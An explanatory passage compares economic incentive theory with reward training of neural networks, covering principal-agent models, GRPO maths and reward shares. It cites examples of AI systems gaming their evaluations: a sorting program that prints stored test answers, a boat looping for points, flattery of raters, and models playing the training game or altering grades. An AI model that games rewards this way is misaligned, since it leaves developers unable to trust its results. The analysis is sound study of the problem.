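# Is training on a reward signal always a maximally high-powered incentive?

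## What it means to call a reward a high-powered incentive

In economics, an incentive is high-powered when an agent's pay depends strongly on measured results, as with a sales commission, and low-powered when it depends on them weakly or not at all, as with a monthly salary. AI developers use something that resembles pay when they train neural networks. They score what the network does and then change the network so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. People who study this training disagree about how high-powered it is.

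On one view, reward training is as high-powered as an incentive can be, because the score is the only thing that shapes a trained network. An employee's behavior, by contrast, depends on their character and private life as well as their pay. On the opposing view, reward training is closer to a flat wage for someone who already has aims, because today's networks learn dispositions from an enormous amount of human writing before anyone scores them, and the score only adjusts those dispositions.

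### How developers train a network on a reward

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns probabilities to what might come next. Researchers call such a network a policy when they treat it as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible answer or action. A reward is a number that the training process assigns to an answer or action and uses to compute a change to the parameters. Reinforcement learning is the family of methods that train a policy this way.

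Modern language models are first pretrained to predict a very large body of text. All later training is called post-training. It turns the pretrained model into an assistant or an agent that carries out tasks, and it usually includes training on rewards, which is quite different in kind from pretraining. *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, a page in the online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes current AIs as trained both to imitate human text and to solve synthetic challenges.

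Suppose a developer wants a model to write programs that sort lists of numbers. The developer prepares ten tests, each a list with its correct ordering, and leaves them where the model can read them. A program that passes all ten earns a reward of 1, and any other program earns 0. Before reward training, the policy might put 70 percent of its probability on programs with a bug, 29 percent on programs that really sort, and 1 percent on programs that recognise the ten lists and print stored answers. These starting probabilities are called the policy's prior. Training samples many programs from the policy, runs the tests, and adjusts the parameters to make programs like the successful ones more probable. Buggy programs become less probable, while programs that sort and programs that print stored answers both become more probable, because both earned a 1. Researchers call printing stored answers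 specification gaming, which means scoring well by a route the developer did not intend.

This procedure uses the reward as a number in a calculation that changes the network. The reward is usually not part of the network's input, and the network receives nothing it could keep or spend.

### Incentive power in economics

The economist Oliver Williamson popularised the phrase "high-powered incentives" when he asked why one large firm does not organise all production. In *The Limits of Firms*, Williamson (1985) defined a high-powered incentive as the position of a residual claimant, someone who keeps a stream of net revenue that depends partly on their own effort. An independent supplier is a residual claimant because it keeps whatever remains after costs. Salaries are low-powered, as are cost-plus contracts, under which the buyer reimburses the supplier's costs and adds a margin.

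In teaching notes from MIT, the agent's pay is αs + β, where s is the measured result, β is a fixed sum and α is the power of the incentive. A flat wage has α = 0. A salesperson with a base salary of $3,000 a month and α = 0.1 earns another $100 from an extra $1,000 of sales. With α = 1, the salesperson would keep the whole $1,000, as an owner does. Holmström's (2016) Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, uses the same scale, where zero is no incentive and one is the full incentive an employer would choose if the worker did not mind risk.

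Williamson's main observation was that markets use strong incentives and firms use weak ones. According to his Nobel lecture, *Transaction Cost Economics* (2009), firms make up the difference with administrative control, such as a boss's power to give orders and settle disputes. One reason firms use weak incentives is that strong ones can reward the wrong behavior inside a firm. A manager who keeps this year's net revenue from machines that someone else owns gains by running them hard and putting off maintenance. Tadelis and Williamson (2012), in a handbook chapter also titled *Transaction Cost Economics*, went further and treated weak incentives as a deliberate feature of firms. A department that keeps its own profits has a reason to resist any instruction that costs it money, so a firm that wants its departments to adapt together has to weaken their separate rewards.

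The standard example of the danger in a strong incentive is a teacher whose pay depends on pupils' test scores. Holmström and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, took it from a debate in the United States at the time. Supporters of the scheme expected teachers to work harder. Opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing in order to drill the narrow skills on the test, and preferred a fixed wage. Holmström and Milgrom built a model in which the opponents can be right even when the tests are accurate and teachers respond strongly to money. Holmström recounts a worse outcome than drilling in Atlanta's public schools, where irregular results led to an investigation. Investigators concluded that 44 of 56 schools had cheated on a 2009 test and that 178 teachers and principals had corrected pupils' answers, which resembles the program with the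 stored answers. Holmström adds that most employees are on fixed pay.

α describes only the pay, not what else the worker cares about, which limits its use in the comparison with AI. A one percent commission would determine how someone with no other aim and no fatigue spent every working minute, but it would hardly affect someone absorbed in the craft. An incentive's influence therefore depends on both its power and what it competes with. The two sides of the dispute about reward training disagree mostly about what competes with the reward.

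### The reward function as a contract

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), a computer scientist and a legal scholar, brought the comparison between rewards and contracts into AI research with *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*. What economists call a complete contract would state the agent's reward for every action in every circumstance. Nobody can write one, because people fail to foresee circumstances, drafting takes effort, and courts cannot verify everything that matters. A reward function, the rule that assigns rewards to a system's actions, is incomplete for similar reasons. Designers cannot think of every case, engineering is costly, and some things that people value are hard to express as a score. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield concluded that wrong rewards are routine and largely unavoidable. Their example was a system that OpenAI trained to play a boat-racing video game, with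 the game's points as the reward. The boat circled a group of targets that gave points and never finished the race.

They also noted that the comparison fails in one respect. Human agents "come with their own utility functions", meaning their own aims, and need an incentive to put someone else's interests first. In their account, an AI's goal is whatever its designer sets, and conflict arises only because the reward the designer wrote down differs from what the designer wanted. This is close to the first view of reward training, which treats the stated reward and the system's goal as the same thing.

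A second example from the same paper can be used to support the opposite view. A robot earns rewards for carrying boxes across a room, and it knocks over a vase in its path because its reward function does not cover vases. A human mover whose contract also doesn't cover them walks around the vase. The mover expects to pay for any damage, lose future work or feel ashamed, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield treat these expectations as implied terms that fill the gaps in the contract. Their robot had no access to such terms. A language model trained on millions of pages about breakages, apologies and manners may have some, which is why pretraining is so important to the second view. The 2018 paper did not build or test such a system, and *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026), which develops the contract idea into an optimisation problem, describes it as mostly a conceptual framework.

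The economist Robin Hanson used the economics of agency to criticise predictions of AI catastrophe. In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, he wrote that an agent "is someone you pay to assist you". Carlier and Davidson (2020) replied in the forum essay *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* that the economists' models do not transfer easily to AI. The reason they ranked least serious was that the models assume an agent works because it is paid. They wrote that AI systems will probably get no wage and will work for people because that is their default behaviour. They thought this made little difference, since one could replace the wage with another resource, such as computing power. But that only works for a system that already wants computing power, and much of the debate is about whether training produces a system that wants anything of the kind.

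Some economists still treat the reward as a literal wage. *Teaming Up with AI* (2026) models an AI agent as maximising the user's payment minus the cost of the work, and acknowledges that this partly conflates the agent with the company that sells it. The assumption is reasonable for a company, but it has no bearing on a training reward, which is a number used in a calculation.

An employer pays wages out of the value the worker produces, and a strong incentive puts risk on the worker, who will want compensation for it. A trainer, by contrast, gives up nothing by assigning a reward. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) accordingly writes the trainer's objective in terms of the behaviour that rewards induce and leaves out the rewards themselves. Two of the economists' reasons for weakening incentives, expense and risk, therefore don't apply to a neural network, but the difficulty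 of measuring everything that matters still does.

### Three senses of "maximally high-powered"

A wage affects behavior because the worker anticipates it, as when a salesperson makes a call with the commission in mind. A training reward arrives after an act and changes whatever produced that act. Because of this difference, the claim that reward training is maximally high-powered can mean three things.

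Calling a reward a high-powered incentive can be a claim about the training rule, that only reward enters the calculation that changes the network. This is true in the sorting example, but developers often add other terms, such as a penalty for drifting too far from the starting network.

Calling a reward a high-powered incentive can be a claim about how much of the finished network's behaviour is due to reward and how much was there before. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, represent this with a quantity λ, here called the reward share. In their model a system weighs each measured aspect of its work by λr + (1 − λ)w, where r is the aspect's weight in the evaluation and w is the weight that the people it works for would want. An aspect that the evaluation misses gets only (1 − λ)w. If no test checks whether a program is readable, then at λ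 = 0.9 the system gives readability a tenth of the weight those people would want, and at λ = 1 it gives it none. Wang and Huang prove that such a system will neglect what the evaluation misses, but they assume that λ lies strictly between 0 and 1. Their theorem therefore starts from a reward share below the maximum and cannot establish what the share is.

They propose to estimate λ by comparing a system's behaviour with and without evaluation. This measures how much the system's behaviour currently depends on evaluation. But a reward could also have built a habit that persists without evaluation, and the comparison would then give a λ near zero even though the reward created the behaviour. Measuring the reward's contribution also requires comparing the network before and after reward training.

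Finally, it can be a claim about motive, that the trained system pursues reward and picks actions because they will score well. A strict version is the reward optimizer, a system that reliably chooses reward over doing the task when it can have only one. It would set its own score to 1 without producing a working program rather than produce a working program that scored 0. *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* argues that a capable model which understood its own training would have an incentive to "play the training game", while the researcher Alex Turner has argued that, by default, a trained system does not aim at reward. Wang and Huang's λ is neutral between these views, because their model requires only that the system behave as if it were maximising something.

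People often first reason that reward shapes everything about a model because the training calculation uses nothing else, but that conclusion also depends on what the model was like before training. For example, a model that already writes correct sorting programs 95 times in 100 could be trained on the tests alone until it succeeds 99 times in 100. The calculation would use only reward, but the model would already have had its grasp of the programming language, its habits in naming variables and nearly all of its skill at sorting.

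A large effect on behaviour also doesn't show what the motive is. If the boat-racing system began with random parameters, reward shaped practically all of its steering, yet the system might be pursuing points, pursuing the targets, or simply steering left whenever the screen looks a certain way. All three produce the same circles on that course. If the developers stopped training and counting points, and nothing on the screen changed, the boat would keep circling, as one would expect of a habit. *Why would an AI steer toward anything other than what it was trained to steer toward?*, from the same online supplement, makes the general point that trained behaviour is a balance among inner mechanisms, and that the balance may shift when the surroundings or the system's abilities change.

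A system can also pursue a score that was never used to train it. For example, a model that has only been pretrained, without any reward, has been trained on many stories about students who would do anything for top marks. If someone asks it to continue such a story and connects its output to a real grading program, it may well try to alter the grades.

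## Why a flat wage works for an employee with motives of their own

A flat wage pays the same for an idle hour as for a busy one. A worker who cared only about money and disliked all effort would do nothing for it, yet most employees earn a flat wage and most of them work. Holmström and Milgrom's explanation of why employers choose flat wages so often assumes that people will do some work even when nobody pays them for results.

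### A teacher with two tasks

The model allows any number of tasks, but two are enough to describe the teacher whose pay depends on pupils' test scores. Suppose the teacher spends t₁ hours a week preparing discussions and essays, which the test does not cover, and t₂ hours preparing drills for the test. The test result s equals t₂ plus random noise, and pay is αs + β.

Because of the noise, the teacher cannot be sure what the work will earn. Holmström and Milgrom summarise the teacher's position with a certainty equivalent, the guaranteed sum of money that the teacher would find just as good as the uncertain pay together with the effort of earning it. Here it is

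αt₂ + β − C(t₁ + t₂) − ½kα²σ²

The first two terms are the expected pay. C is the personal cost of the hours, expressed in money. The last term is a charge for risk, where σ² is the variance of the noise and k is the teacher's aversion to risk. If the fixed sum is $100, α is 2, and the teacher drills for 12 hours, the expected pay is $124. If those hours cost the teacher $2 in discomfort and the risk charge is $1 (with k = 0.1 and σ² = 5), the arrangement is worth a guaranteed $121 to the teacher.

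C depends only on the total number of hours, so an hour on drills makes the next hour of any task more tiring. The employer chooses α to maximise the joint gain of employer and worker, which is the value of the work minus C and the risk charge. The fixed sum β only moves money between them.

Pay that rises in a straight line is practical as well as mathematically convenient. Holmström gives the example of a salesperson who earns a bonus for passing a monthly target. If they are far below the target near the end of the month, they may hold sales back to get a head start on the next one. With straight-line pay, every sale earns the same amount whenever it is made.

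If the worker had only one task, the best α would be 1/(1 + kσ²c″), where c″ is how quickly extra hours become more burdensome. With the numbers above and c″ = 1, that is about 0.67. More noise or more fear of risk lowers α, but never to zero. A theory with one task therefore predicts some commission almost everywhere. Holmström and Milgrom thought one of its most troubling failures was that it couldn't explain why incentive clauses are so scarce. In home renovation, for example, builders often finish late and make the homeowner miserable, yet the contracts seldom reward finishing on time, although contracts for commercial buildings often do.

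### Work that nobody pays for

Holmström and Milgrom assumed that a worker "may take pleasure in working up to some limit", whereas most earlier models treated all work as unpleasant. At this limit, which they called t̄, the marginal cost of work is zero. One more hour is neither a pleasure nor a burden, and the worker needs an incentive only to go further. They explain in a footnote that economists had been able to ignore this because, with one task, the amount people would do unpaid doesn't affect the best contract. With several tasks it can matter a great deal, because unpaid work may be the only source of the things that nobody can measure.

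Holmström and Milgrom's first proposition is about a home contractor. The homeowner can measure whether the job is finished on time, but not courtesy, attention to detail or helpful advice. Holmström and Milgrom assume that the job is worthless if the contractor completely ignores the unmeasured part. They then compare a fixed wage with the two alternatives and prove that it is the best straight-line contract.

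Under a fixed wage, the contractor works up to t̄ hours and doesn't care how they are divided, so the homeowner can ask for the best division, and the work has positive value. Under any positive bonus for the measured part, only hours spent on that part earn extra, so the contractor spends every hour there and the job is worthless. Under a penalty for measured results, the contractor avoids the measured part and works less than t̄ in total, which is worse than a fixed wage with the hours well divided. The result holds even for a contractor who doesn't mind risk, so it applies where risk is no reason to weaken an incentive, as with a neural network.

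Suppose the teacher spends t₁ hours on drills and t₂ hours on discussions, for a total of T. Let the teacher's cost be ½(T − 10)², so that t̄ is 10, and let the value to the school be t₁ × t₂. On a flat wage the teacher works 10 hours, the school asks for 5 of each, and the work is worth 25. If the school adds a bonus of 2 for each unit of the test result, the teacher adds hours until the next one costs 2, which happens at 12 hours. All 12 go to drills, because discussions are just as tiring and earn no bonus. The school gets two more hours, but the work is worth 12 × 0 = 0.

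A smaller bonus would not help, because even at a rate of 0.01 the teacher spends all 10.01 hours on drills. The flat wage isn't ideal either. If the school could measure both tasks without error, it could pay 10 for each hour of either, and the teacher would work 20 hours, divided as the school liked. That work would be worth 100 and cost the teacher 50, for a joint gain of 50, compared with 25 under the flat wage. The school accepts the smaller gain because it can't measure discussions.

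If t̄ is 0, the cost is ½T² and the teacher has no wish to work. The flat wage now yields no hours and no value. The bonus of 2 yields two hours of drills, which are also worth nothing, so the school still does no better by adding it. Weakening an incentive helps when the worker has another motive that can take over, and for a language model the obvious candidate is whatever it acquired in pretraining.

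Ownership can play a similar role. Holmström and Milgrom point to fast-food chains, which run some restaurants themselves and franchise others that are otherwise very similar. A franchisee pays the chain a royalty of at most 10 percent of sales, which amounts to a commission of at least 90 percent, while the manager of a company-owned restaurant typically gets no explicit incentive. In their model, the chain can safely reward a franchisee strongly for sales because the franchisee also owns the long-term value of the business and would lose by running it down. A manager who owns nothing would neglect that value if paid only for sales.

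The teacher in this example is an extreme case. The model predicts that the teacher would abandon class discussion for a cent, which no real teacher would do, only because it assumes that the two tasks are perfect substitutes and that the teacher is indifferent between them. Holmström and Milgrom also consider tasks that help each other, as when teaching basic skills makes it easier to teach reasoning. A bonus for the measured task then becomes more attractive because it also encourages the unmeasured one. In another variant, with a more general cost function, an employee's best commission need not be exactly zero, though it is always lower than an independent contractor's. The prediction that employees should have weak incentives is therefore more robust than the prediction that they should have none.

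### Employees who care which task they do

Real employees often prefer some parts of a job to others. Chaigneau and Sahuguet (2026), in *Misaligned Agents*, build this into a model of a manager who divides a fixed budget between two purposes. The manager chooses the share

a = p + (b₁ε₁ − b₂ε₂)/c

for the first purpose. Here p is the share the manager would choose with no bonus, b₁ and b₂ are the bonus rates for the two measured results, and ε₁ and ε₂ are how much extra spending would raise each measured result at that moment, which the manager knows and the firm doesn't. The constant c is how much the manager dislikes departing from p. When c is large, a bonus moves the manager only a little.

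Chaigneau and Sahuguet also describe a product manager who can either cut costs, which the firm measures well, or improve quality, which it measures badly. Suppose the firm wants effort split evenly on average, c is 10, ε₁ averages 1, and the firm pays a bonus of 1 for measured savings and none for quality. A manager who agrees with the firm, with p = 0.5, puts an average of 60 percent of their effort into cutting costs. A manager who cares more about quality, with p = 0.4, puts in the 50 percent the firm wants. The firm could get the same average from the first manager by paying no bonus, but then that manager would have no reason to put more effort into savings when savings were easy.

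Chaigneau and Sahuguet prove that when one result is measured better than the other, the firm generally does best to hire a manager biased toward the badly measured one. It can then use a strong incentive for the well-measured result and rely on the manager's bias to protect the other. An employee's own motives can therefore make a strong incentive safer, whereas in Holmström and Milgrom's model they make a weak one workable. But if the manager has no private knowledge, or if the measures are either pure noise or perfect, the firm prefers a manager who shares its priorities.

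This is a theoretical result, and the evidence Chaigneau and Sahuguet offer for it is indirect. For example, they note that firms with public environmental commitments tie little of their chief executives' pay to environmental results. Critics call this window dressing, but the model would explain it if those firms had hired people who already cared. They add that a firm can get the preferences it needs by selecting people who have them or by training its recruits. Developers of language models do something like both, although the same process produces the "recruit" and trains it.

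The ratio b/c is useful for thinking about AI. Holmström and Milgrom's teacher has no attachment to any division of the hours, so even the smallest bonus determines how the teacher divides them. A manager with c = 10 moves by a tenth for the same bonus that would move the teacher completely. Both have motives of their own, but only the manager's motives concern what the bonus changes. A language model with only a general readiness to complete tasks would resemble the teacher, and one with a settled dislike of cheating would resemble the manager.

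### How strongly employees respond to pay

Employees with motives of their own still care about money. In *Performance Pay and Productivity*, Lazear (1996) studied Safelite Glass, the largest installer of car windows in the United States, as it moved its installers from hourly wages to piece rates in 1994 and 1995. The new scheme paid an average of about $20 per window and guaranteed roughly $11 an hour to anyone who would have earned less. The records covered 19 months and 3,707 installers, most of whom worked under both schemes.

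Installers on hourly wages fitted an average of 2.69 windows in an eight-hour day, and installers on piece rates fitted 3.23. After adjusting for month and year, Lazear put the increase in output at 36 percent. Part of this came from changes in the workforce, because piece rates kept productive installers and attracted more of them. When Lazear compared installers with their own earlier records, output rose by 20 percent and pay by 9.6 percent. The effect grew over the following year, which suggests that the installers were not responding only to the novelty.

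The published version, Lazear (2000), reports that output per worker rose 44 percent and that profits also rose. The working paper gave 36 percent because it treated a coefficient of 0.36 on the logarithm of output as a 36 percent increase. The exact conversion is about 43 percent, which probably explains much of the gap.

Installing windows suits a piece rate unusually well. The company's computers counted every window, and bad work soon showed up as broken glass. An installer whose window broke had to buy the new glass and replace it without pay. Under another arrangement, a random colleague did the repair unpaid, which brought pressure from the rest of the shop. Almost no part of the job went unmeasured. Lazear therefore did not conclude that every firm should copy Safelite. He thought firms that keep hourly wages probably gain something from them, such as cheaper monitoring or better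 quality. The study is good evidence that ordinary workers respond strongly to pay, but it does not contradict Holmström and Milgrom's warning about unmeasured tasks.

The 2.69 windows a day shouldn't be read as a measure of t̄ either, because an hourly wage usually comes with a minimum standard, and a worker who keeps falling below it loses the job. Lazear remarks that such a wage could itself be called performance pay. Holmström points out that people also work hard to impress those who decide on promotions. The desire to impress them can be strong enough to make bonuses unnecessary, but it can also go wrong in the way that bonuses do, since some achievements are easier for a superior to see. Employees on a flat wage therefore do some of their work for a later reward.

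Firms also limit what else employees can do with their working time. In a study of the electronics industry that Holmström cites, independent sales representatives earned only commission and could sell other companies' products, while sales employees earned fixed wages and could not. A flat wage works for the employees partly because the firm prohibits the most tempting other uses of their time.

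The contrast between an employee with a character and a network with only a reward is overstated, because employees also respond to pay, and much of what looks like character on the job is a response to supervision and prospects. Holmström and Milgrom assume, without estimating it, that t̄, the amount of work an employee will do without incentive pay, is positive. But their argument requires only some willingness to do the unmeasured work, and few people who have worked in an office would doubt that it exists.

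### The reward share in an AI system

Wang and Huang adapted the model to AI in March 2026. Their system produces output with N qualities, such as correctness, readability and politeness, and the evaluation covers only K of them. The system has a fixed budget of effort, which one can think of as computation, and effort spent on each quality has diminishing returns. It splits the budget among the qualities according to their weights, which are λr + (1 − λ)w for an evaluated quality and (1 − λ)w for any other. Here λ is the reward share, r is the weight the evaluation gives the quality, and w is the weight people would want it to have.

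The system has a fixed amount of effort to divide, and each evaluated quality keeps more of its proper weight than a missed one does, so effort moves away from the qualities the evaluation misses and toward those it covers. Wang and Huang also prove that the output as a whole is worth less than it could be, and they use the same weights to explain flattery. If human raters struggle to tell a correct but unwelcome answer from a pleasing wrong one, the evaluation gives pleasantness too much weight, and the system puts too much effort into it.

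The proof gives the direction of the error, and its size depends on λ. Suppose a program's correctness and readability matter equally, but only correctness is evaluated. Suppose also that r and w both equal 1, and that each quality grows with the square root of the effort spent on it. The table shows the share of effort that goes to readability and the loss compared with an even split.

| Reward share λ | Effort on readability | Loss of total value |
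|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | none |
| 0.1 | 45% | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 5% |
| 0.9 | 1% | 23% |
| 1 | 0% | 29% |

Hardly anyone would notice the neglect that Wang and Huang prove at λ = 0.1, but at λ = 0.9 the program is almost unreadable. The losses would be much greater if readability were essential, as the unmeasured part of the contractor's job was, because total neglect would then destroy the value of everything else.

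Wang and Huang's second result is about systems that use many tools. Each new tool adds qualities to check, such as whether the system uses it correctly, and also interacts with the existing tools. If every pair of tools needs a check, 10 tools give at least 55 qualities and 100 tools give at least 5,050. A developer who adds five checks per tool would cover 50 of the 55, but only 500 of the 5,050. Wang and Huang's first proof doesn't support their conclusion that the damage must grow along with the uncovered share. In the square-root example with λ = 0.5, evaluating one of 100 equal qualities loses about half a percent of the total value, compared with 5 percent when evaluating one of two, because the favoured quality draws effort from so many others that each loses little. The damage would grow if the evaluation also gave the few covered qualities ever larger weights.

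If the system in the table spent half its effort on readability when unevaluated and a fifth when evaluated, Wang and Huang's proposed comparison of the two conditions would give λ = 0.5. The calculation requires knowing how effort turns into quality and having r and w on the same scale. A system with λ = 0.1 and r = 9 would divide its effort the same way, so a value for λ means little without a fixed scale. Wang and Huang also suggest varying the system's budget and how much of it each kind of effort uses, to see whether the system's choices are consistent enough for any set of weights to describe them. They left these experiments for future work.

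Another difficulty is that the formula assumes everything outside the reward share is what people want, so a system with λ = 0 is perfectly aligned. But a language model's earlier dispositions could include laziness, flattery or a fondness for dramatic stories. A more general formula would replace (1 − λ)w with (1 − λ)u, where u is the weights the system already had. In Chaigneau and Sahuguet's model, the corresponding term for the manager is p, which can differ from what the firm would choose.

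The most important limitation for this dispute is that Wang and Huang assume λ instead of deriving it from the training of a network. Other contract models make similar assumptions. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, for example, also treats the language model as the agent, and it assumes an entropy term that limits the model's pursuit of reward. This term favours spreading probability over several answers instead of putting it all on the best-scoring one.

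λ would be hard to derive because training could raise or lower it. Wang and Huang describe training on human preferences as a way to lower λ, since a system that has absorbed what people want no longer depends on the evaluation to behave well. Someone who thinks that reward shapes everything would expect more training to raise it. This problem doesn't arise in Holmström and Milgrom's model because a bonus, unlike a training reward, doesn't change the teacher's tastes or how burdensome the teacher finds the hours.

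Once r and w are on a common scale, the disagreement about whether reward training is maximally high-powered is about whether λ is close to 1. People who think it is close to 1 see a network as the teacher with t̄ = 0, who does only what the bonus pays for. Their opponents think λ is well below 1 for a pretrained model. We can use economics to work out what follows from either value, but the value itself depends on how training works.

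## How a reward changes a network, step by step

Developers usually train language models on rewards with policy-gradient methods. These methods make many small changes to a network's parameters, each in the direction that would most quickly raise the average reward of the network's answers. A common version is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in its 2024 paper *DeepSeekMath*. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) calls GRPO the workhorse of current training on answers that a program can check.

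### One update

To train the model that writes sorting programs, the trainer samples four programs for the same prompt and runs the tests. Three programs fail and earn 0, and one passes and earns 1, so the average reward is 0.25. The trainer subtracts this average from each reward to get what researchers call the advantage, which is −0.25 for each failure and +0.75 for the success. The trainer then adjusts the parameters to make the passing program more probable and the failing ones less probable, and samples again from the changed network.

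To see where this rule comes from, let R(y) be the reward of an answer y and π(y) the probability that the policy gives it. The average reward is J = Σ π(y)R(y), summed over all possible answers. Its gradient, ∇J, is the direction in which a small change to the parameters raises J fastest:

∇J = Σ R(y) ∇π(y) = Σ π(y) R(y) ∇log π(y)

The last form is an average over the policy's own answers, so the trainer can estimate it from a sample instead of listing every possible answer. The gradient ∇log π(y) is the direction that makes answer y more probable, and the reward only scales the step in that direction.

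Subtracting a constant b from every reward doesn't change the average update. It adds −b Σ π(y) ∇log π(y), which equals −b∇Σ π(y), and this is zero because the probabilities always add up to 1. Trainers subtract the average reward because it makes the estimate of the update less noisy.

A language model turns internal scores, called logits, into probabilities with a function called softmax. The probability of option a is proportional to e^θ(a), where θ(a) is its logit. In a simplified policy with a separate logit for each behaviour, the gradient is

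π(a) × (r(a) − r̄)

where r(a) is the behaviour's reward and r̄ is the average, as Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, set out. In the sorting example, the policy began with 70 percent on buggy programs, 29 percent on programs that really sort, and 1 percent on programs that print stored answers. The average reward is 0.3. The gradient is −0.21 for buggy programs, +0.203 for real sorting and +0.007 for stored answers. Real sorting and stored answers earn the same reward, but the push on real sorting is 29 times as large because the policy produces it 29 times as often.

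With a single sample, by contrast, a less probable option gets a larger update for the same advantage. *Logit Dynamics in Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2025) tabulates how far sampling an option moves its own logit. The logit moves by 0.9 times the advantage if the option's probability is 10 percent, and by 0.1 times if it is 90 percent. A rare success therefore gets a large update, but only on the few occasions when it is sampled.

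### The case for calling the reward maximal

Holmström and Milgrom's formula for the teacher subtracts the costs of effort and risk, but J contains only the average reward, so the reward doesn't have to compensate for effort or outweigh any other aim. If one behaviour earns even slightly more than another, J is higher when the policy always chooses the first.

Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) prove a version of this in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*. Their policy mixes several fixed behaviours, and training changes only the weight of each. If training follows the gradient of the average reward indefinitely, the weight of every behaviour that earns less than the best one falls to zero. This happens however small the difference in reward is, though the size of the difference affects how long it takes.

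A training update can change a model's preferences, whereas a bonus leaves a worker's preferences as they are and has to work against any that oppose it. A model's dislike of cheating, if it has one, is a pattern in the same parameters that training adjusts. When cheating earns more reward, the update can make cheating more probable by weakening that dislike.

I think "maximal" fairly describes where unlimited training would lead a simple policy, provided that the policy gives every behaviour some probability. But real training stops after a finite number of updates, and how far it gets depends on where it started.

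### When the size of the reward cancels

GRPO adds a step to the calculation above. After subtracting the group's average reward, it divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards vary. For the rewards 0, 0, 0 and 1, the standard deviation is about 0.43, and the advantages become −0.58 three times and +1.73. If the reward for passing the tests is 0.01 instead of 1, the average and the standard deviation both shrink by a factor of 100, so the advantages stay the same.

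| Rewards for four answers | Advantages under GRPO | Advantages without the division |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 1 | −0.58, −0.58, −0.58, +1.73 | −0.25, −0.25, −0.25, +0.75 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0.01 | −0.58, −0.58, −0.58, +1.73 | −0.0025, −0.0025, −0.0025, +0.0075 |
| 5, 5, 5, 6 | −0.58, −0.58, −0.58, +1.73 | −0.25, −0.25, −0.25, +0.75 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

In the economists' notation, GRPO makes the same update for a reward of αs + β for any β and any positive α. A one percent commission and a hundred percent commission differ greatly in incentive power, but they are the same incentive under GRPO. The closest case in the wage models is the teacher who gives up class discussion for one cent of extra pay.

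Some variants of GRPO drop the division by the standard deviation. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) proposed one called Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO Done Right", because dividing by a small standard deviation gives extra weight to questions that the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, says that dividing by a small standard deviation can also make training unstable. Bay and Yearick calculate the difference for rewards of 0 and 1. If k of G answers are correct, the size of a GRPO update is proportional to √(k(G − k))/G, and without the division it is proportional to the square of that. Under GRPO, a group with one correct answer out of eight gets 66 percent of the update that an evenly split group gets, compared with 44 percent without the division.

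*Prompts Live on an Arc* (2026) shows that training without the division optimizes the plain average success rate. GRPO, which keeps the division, optimizes a transformed version of that rate. Both objectives are highest when every answer succeeds.

Without the division, a reward of 0.01 gives an update a hundredth as large as a reward of 1. A developer can make up for this with a larger learning rate, the number that multiplies every update. Common optimisers such as Adam also cancel most of the effect of scaling all rewards by the same factor, because they divide each parameter's change by the recent size of its gradients. The overall size of a reward therefore affects, at most, the speed of training.

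Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield applied a lesson from Holmström and Milgrom to self-driving cars, where speed is easy to reward and letting other drivers in is hard to reward reliably. They suggested that the reward for speed may need to be lower than it could be. Under GRPO, halving only the reward for speed could change which of several drives score above the average, and so what the training reinforces. Halving the entire reward would have no effect, so a developer who wants to follow the economists' advice and weaken an incentive has to weaken it relative to other parts of the reward.

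### A literal flat wage

If every answer earns the same reward, each reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero. In GRPO the standard deviation is also zero, and trainers make no update. A literally flat wage therefore leaves the pretrained model unchanged. The model still writes programs, 29 percent of which sort correctly, just as an employee on a fixed salary still does some work.

The fixed part of a wage also gives a worker a reason to stay with the firm. A constant reward has no such role in training, because a network cannot leave.

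Groups whose answers happen to be all correct or all wrong have the same effect within ordinary training. Bay and Yearick applied their formulas to Big-Math, a set of 215,608 mathematics problems with recorded success rates. They calculated that with eight answers to each problem, 44 percent of groups would be of this kind and would contribute nothing. A method called DAPO discards these groups and samples more.

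Without the subtraction, a constant reward of 1 would make every sampled answer a little more probable. These pushes cancel on average, but each one moves the policy, so it can still change at random. *Gradient dynamics in reinforcement learning* (2022) describes training as a steady drift toward actions with higher rewards plus random motion from sampling. A random reward that doesn't depend on the answer also has no average effect in the basic formula, although experiments with random rewards, described in a later section, have sometimes changed models considerably.

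### An incentive to choose and an incentive to learn

*Misaligned by Design* (Autor, Caplin and colleagues, 2025) applies the economics of incentives to the training of classifiers, here networks that sort images into categories. A classifier learns from labelled examples instead of rewards for its own actions, but training lowers a score, called the loss function, that works much like a reward with the sign reversed.

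Suppose that missing a case of pneumonia on a chest X-ray is 99 times as bad as a false alarm. Engineers often build this into the loss function by making errors on pneumonia cases count 99 times as much. Autor and colleagues compared this method with training on an ordinary loss function and then adjusting the predicted probabilities for the 99-to-1 ratio. They judged both methods by the weighted loss, which is what the first method trains on.

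The second method did better, with an average weighted loss on pneumonia of 0.749 over five runs, compared with 0.805 for the network trained on the weighted loss. Its worst run, at 0.755, had a lower loss than the other method's best, at 0.796. Its average loss was also lower in the six other comparisons, by 1.4 percent for another lung finding and up to 27 percent for recognising cats in a standard set of photographs. The gains were smaller when Autor and colleagues scored the final decisions instead of the probabilities. The score rose by about 6 percent for pneumonia and did not change on average for two other chest findings.

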